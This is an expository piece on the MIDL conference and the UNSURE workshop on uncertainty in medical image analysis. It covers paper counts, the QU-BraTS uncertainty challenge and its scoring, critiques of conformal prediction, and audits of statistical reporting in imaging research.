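Submissions roughly doubled between 2019 and 2023, then dipped. The number of accepted papers grew faster, partly because the organizers accepted a larger share of submissions. They accepted 53% in 2019, 66% in 2023 and 71% in 2024, when Sudre, Mehta and colleagues chose 20 papers from 28, about five more than the 2019 rate would have yielded. UNSURE was easier to get into than MIDL had been in London, which is normal for a workshop.

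### The joint day planned for 2026

UNSURE has gradually merged its program with those of related events. MICCAI's *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), the page for that year's tutorial, announced a joint event with the workshop. For 2026 the organizers added iMIMIC, a workshop on interpretability, or how people can understand why a model gives a particular answer. MICCAI (2026) scheduled all three for Sunday 27 September in the same room, under the theme "Uncertainty".

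UQinMIA published a more detailed timetable. The morning tutorial included lectures on out-of-distribution analysis and conformal prediction, the two topics UNSURE had added to its call. Olivier Colliot of the Paris Brain Institute was to give a keynote on uncertainty in performance estimates, or how far one can trust a reported accuracy figure. UNSURE had an hour before lunch and an hour after, compared with a full day in Vancouver. It was then to share a poster session with iMIMIC, and the day was to end with a panel discussion for all three events.

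Both timetables were drawn up before the event, so neither confirms that the workshop took place. MICCAI marked its schedule as tentative and gave UNSURE a single slot from 13:30 to 15:30, which doesn't match the tutorial's timetable.

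## How far the two venues changed attention to reliability

MIDL and UNSURE may have given researchers a place to present work on reliability, led them to do more of it, or changed how hospitals use imaging models. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because a workshop can be well attended every year without changing clinical practice.

### A place to present the work

There is good evidence that the two venues gave research on reliability a place. UNSURE accepted just over 100 papers from 2019 to 2025 under a call devoted to uncertainty and safety, and MIDL opened its 2020 program with a session on uncertainty. But conferences were already open to this research. Arbel's group presented its lesion study at MICCAI in 2018, and MIDL's first call included uncertainty estimation. UNSURE added a regular meeting for people who worked on the subject.

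Several of those people also had roles elsewhere.

| Person | MIDL | UNSURE | MELBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tal Arbel | Program chair, 2020 | Organizer, 2019–2020; panellist, 2023 | Co-founder, editor-in-chief |
| Adrian Dalca | Reviewer, 2019 | Organizer, 2019–2023 | Launching editor |
| William (Sandy) Wells | Keynote chair, 2019 | Organizer or editor, 2019–2025 | Founding team |
| Christian Baumgartner | Proceedings editor, 2023 | Organizer, 2019–2023 | None documented |
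| Carole Sudre | Author of uncertainty papers, 2019 and 2020 | Organizer or editor, 2019–2025 | None documented |

In addition, Ben Glocker and Ender Konukoglu helped edit MIDL's 2019 proceedings and later gave keynotes at UNSURE.

The overlap could mean that people carried ideas between the venues, or that a small group already interested in uncertainty kept meeting at both. For Sudre, at least, the dates fit the second explanation better, since she co-authored a paper on uncertainty at MIDL three months before the first UNSURE workshop.

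Organizers can direct attention to a subject. Authors learn from a call for papers which topics reviewers will consider relevant. A keynote can introduce a subject to people who came for something else, although this works better at a general conference than at a workshop whose audience chose the subject. Younger researchers may take a prize as a sign of what senior researchers value. A special issue is probably the most tangible incentive, because it lets authors turn a conference paper into a journal article.

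MIDL's call for papers listed the same topics in 2019 and 2020, so the list can't explain any difference in how much uncertainty research the two meetings published.

### Counting titles

The table gives a rough count of papers about reliability in four volumes of the MIDL proceedings: PMLR's *International Conference on Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* (2019), the 2020 volume that Arbel and colleagues edited, the 2023 volume from Oguz and colleagues, and the latest, from Huo, Gao and colleagues (2026). Under the narrow rule, a paper counts if its title contains "uncertainty", "Bayesian" or "out-of-distribution" (or "OOD"). The wide rule adds "confidence", "failure" and any form of "calibrate".

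| Year | Papers | Narrow rule | Wide rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 47 | 1 (2.1%) | 2 (4.3%) |
| 2020 | 65 | 6 (9.2%) | 6 (9.2%) |
| 2023 | 112 | 5 (4.5%) | 7 (6.3%) |
| 2026 | 221 | 10 (4.5%) | 15 (6.8%) |

Under the narrow rule, the number of qualifying papers rose from one to six in the year Arbel was a program chair, and their share more than quadrupled. With counts this small, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four even if both meetings had the same underlying rate (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.24).

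The later volumes are stronger evidence against a lasting effect. By 2023 the share had fallen to about half its 2020 level, and it was the same in 2026. The number of matching papers reached ten, but the conference had more than tripled in size. The fall is smaller under the wide rule. The table also omits the meetings in between, so 2020 may not have been the peak.

At least four of the six papers from 2020 came from people close to these venues, and none came from Arbel's own group. Sudre co-authored one, and another came from Max-Heinrich Laves, who won UNSURE's prize later that year. Geert Litjens, one of MIDL's founders, and Mert Sabuncu, from Arbel's team at MELBA, each co-authored one. The single match in 2019, Sudre's paper, also came from someone close to the venues but outside Arbel's group.

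Matching by title misses a good deal of relevant work. Neither rule catches the paper on features lost in MRI reconstruction that won MIDL's 2020 award, another 2020 paper on how badly X-ray models transfer between datasets, or a 2026 paper on abstention, in which a model declines to answer. A title can also match for the wrong reason. The wide rule catches a 2019 paper on "confidence accumulation", a way of finding cell nuclei. One of the five papers matched in 2023 tested a model on scans from other hospitals but did not try to detect unfamiliar scans. Without it, the share for that year is 3.6%.

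### Other reasons to study uncertainty

Even a clear rise would not have shown that the venues caused it. The main methods came from general machine learning, and researchers could read about them before either venue existed. Mehta and colleagues credit Bayesian deep learning papers from 2016 and 2017, including the one on dropout, with widespread adoption in medical image analysis. Another method from that period was the deep ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. By 2019, computer vision researchers also had their own competition on uncertainty in models that locate objects in photographs.

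Other meetings now cover the same topics. The International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging (ISBI) scheduled a full-day workshop for 9 April 2026 on uncertainty and on evaluating AI for medical video. The announcement on ISBI's *Workshops* page emphasized regulatory science, the study of how to evaluate products for approval. ISBI's *Special Sessions* page listed a session on safety and reliability for the same afternoon, with an invitation to submit work on out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty. UNSURE may have helped make such events normal, but they could have arisen without it.

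Regulators give companies a more direct reason to care about reliability than a workshop's list of topics does, because companies need their approval. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 530 of the first 692 AI healthcare products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration were for medical imaging. The agency recommends confidence intervals, which give a range around a measured performance figure. However, its recommendations concern a model's average performance, so a product could satisfy them without giving doctors an uncertainty estimate for each patient.

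### The QU-BraTS challenge

QU-BraTS, a shared challenge on uncertainty in brain tumour segmentation led by Mehta and Arbel, is better evidence of influence. BraTS, the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge, had for years compared methods for outlining tumours. The uncertainty task also required entrants to give every voxel an uncertainty value from 0 to 100 for each of three tumour regions. Mehta and colleagues published the results in MELBA in 2022.

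Such uncertainty values are hard to score because nobody can supply a voxel's true uncertainty for comparison, whereas experts can outline a tumour. Mehta and colleagues therefore scored how useful the values would be to a clinician who reviews only the uncertain voxels, by checking whether the remaining voxels were correct.

To calculate the score, they excluded every voxel whose uncertainty was at or above a threshold, computed the Dice score on the rest, and repeated this at lower thresholds. If a model is uncertain mainly where it is wrong, its Dice score rises as the threshold falls.

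To keep a model from gaining by calling almost everything uncertain, the score also deducts points for correct voxels that are set aside. Tumour and healthy tissue have separate deductions, because healthy voxels are so numerous that they would otherwise swamp the result. There is no deduction for setting aside errors, since finding them is the purpose. The formula is

score = [D + (1 − T) + (1 − H)] / 3

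where D is the area under the curve of Dice scores across the thresholds. T and H are the corresponding areas for the shares of correct tumour voxels and correct healthy voxels set aside.

The figures below are from two example slices in the study. "Tumour set aside" is the share of correctly labelled tumour voxels that the threshold removed.

| Threshold | Slice A: Dice | Slice A: tumour set aside | Slice B: Dice | Slice B: tumour set aside |
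|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.940 | 0% | 0.920 | 0% |
| 75 | 0.960 | 0% | 0.955 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.965 | 5% | 0.970 | 15% |
| 25 | 0.970 | 10% | 0.975 | 25% |

At the two lowest thresholds, slice B has the better Dice score. But the model gets there by doubting a quarter of the tumour it had labelled correctly. With a plain average over the four thresholds in place of the areas, D is 0.959 for slice A and 0.955 for slice B, and T is 0.038 and 0.100. H is tiny in both cases, at 0.001 and 0.003. The scores are then

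A: (0.959 + 0.962 + 0.999) / 3 = 0.973

B: (0.955 + 0.900 + 0.997) / 3 = 0.951

Slice A wins, almost entirely because the model doubted fewer correct tumour voxels.

Fourteen teams took part in 2020, and the organizers ranked them on 166 test patients. The main result was that good outlines and good uncertainty estimates did not always go together. Four teams tied for 13th out of 78 for their outlines, but for uncertainty one came second, one fifth and two sixth. Each team used its own segmentation network, so the ranking can't show which way of estimating uncertainty was best.

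One team would have come second on the Dice curve alone, but it finished seventh under the full score because of deductions for marking all healthy tissue as uncertain.

The winner, Team SCAN from Bern, also exposed a flaw in the scoring. The team found that it scored better if it treated every voxel it had labelled as tumour as certain and expressed doubt only about the rest. It won comfortably, though it would have ranked sixth on the Dice curve alone. In one example it labelled tumour inside the ventricles, where there was none, and no threshold flagged the mistake. A clinician relying on those estimates would have had no warning of any false alarm. Mehta and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested scoring false alarms and misses separately in future.

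The challenge seems to have grown out of the same interest as UNSURE rather than out of the workshop itself. A preliminary round ran with the 2019 brain tumour challenge, whose workshop met in Shenzhen on the same day as the first UNSURE, so the organizers must have planned the task before either workshop took place. Yarin Gal, one of the challenge's three senior authors with Arbel and Spyridon Bakas, gave a keynote at UNSURE, but not until 2020.

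Other researchers have since used the score. One group, which included Arbel's fellow MIDL program chair Marleen de Bruijne, applied it to outlines of the carotid artery. Such use is modest evidence of influence, but it is easier to trace than any effect of a call for papers or a keynote.

### Criticism from inside the workshop

More research on uncertainty doesn't necessarily make models more reliable, and UNSURE has published criticism on this point. One of its 2023 papers examined conformal prediction's guarantee that a set of answers will contain the right one at a chosen rate. In a version posted online later, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) argue that doctors could easily misread that guarantee.

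Mehrtens and colleagues tested what happens when new cases differ from those used to set up the method. They trained networks to recognize tumour tissue on slides from three clinics. The sets contained the right answer as often as guaranteed on new images from the same clinics, but less often on slides from two other clinics. The guarantee also failed when the researchers changed only the proportion of tumour to healthy images, as might happen if a disease is more common in one region. Setting the method up again with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but every new hospital would need to do the same.

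The guarantee also holds only on average over all patients. In a second test, on seven skin conditions, the method met its overall target but fell short of it for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and exceeded it for ordinary moles. Mehrtens and colleagues give an invented example in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients still averages just over 90%.

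With only two possible answers, such as tumour or no tumour, the sets may be of little use. A method can formally reach 90% coverage but tell the doctor nothing, by answering "either" for 90% of patients and being wrong about the rest.

Despite these objections, Mehrtens and colleagues confirm that the method's guarantee holds when its conditions are met, and they describe remedies such as separate calibration for each group of patients. These remedies need extra data, which is scarcest for rare diseases and might be more useful for training the model. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a different statistical framework, by Anastasios Angelopoulos and others, for users who want to keep only a model's most accurate answers. Angelopoulos, a leading researcher on conformal prediction, gave a keynote at the same 2023 workshop, so its audience could hear from both him and the method's critics.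 UNSURE later added conformal prediction to its call for papers, so the criticism evidently did not deter the organizers.

### Reporting and clinical use

Before a hospital adopts a model, it needs to know how far to trust the published results. A model's average score depends on which patients were in the test set, and this uncertainty is different from the kind in QU-BraTS.

Suppose a model has a mean Dice score of 0.85 on 100 patients, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.85 ± 1.98 × 0.10 / √100, or roughly 0.83 to 0.87. If a paper reports only the 0.85 and a competing model's 0.84, readers can't tell that the true mean could be below 0.84.

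Christodoulou and colleagues examined all 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, the conference that hosted the fifth UNSURE workshop. More than half (54.8%) reported no measure of variation, and only one gave confidence intervals, yet 83.3% claimed to outperform the best existing methods. MICCAI had asked for measures of variation in its reproducibility checklist since at least 2021, which suggests that requests from organizers achieve little unless reviewers enforce them.

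The team could estimate the missing intervals for 77 of the papers. It used results from an earlier competition to predict the standard deviation from the mean Dice score, and checked the predictions against 56 other challenges. The typical interval was 0.03 wide, and the typical gap between the best and second-best method was 0.01. In 64.9% of the papers, the runner-up's mean fell inside the winner's interval. The winner may still have been better, because both methods usually run on the same patients and a paired comparison can detect smaller differences, but readers had no way to tell.

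A follow-up, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), estimated the probability that each claimed improvement was false. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. The evidence for those claims therefore fell short of a conventional standard, but this doesn't mean that all of them were false.

Sudre, one of UNSURE's most persistent organizers, co-authored both audits. In 2018, before UNSURE existed, Arbel and many others published a study which found that rankings in medical imaging competitions were often unstable.

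The audits cover research papers, not the products that hospitals use. The best available statement on clinical use comes from a 2025 survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, in which Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues write that using uncertainty methods in clinical applications "is not common practice". They attribute this to a lack of theory on how to adapt the methods to clinical tasks. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that the estimates are not yet reliable enough. The 2025 survey covers healthcare in general and relies on papers from 2019 and 2024 for this point, so it is not a count of current products.

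None of this links a change in any hospital to MIDL or UNSURE. To show such a link, researchers would have to find out whether clinicians who see uncertainty estimates catch more errors or make better decisions, and then trace the tools back to work at these venues. Research on the first question has begun. One of the ten matching papers at MIDL in 2026 was a study of how uncertainty maps affect people's corrections to a model's outlines of rectal cancer before radiotherapy.
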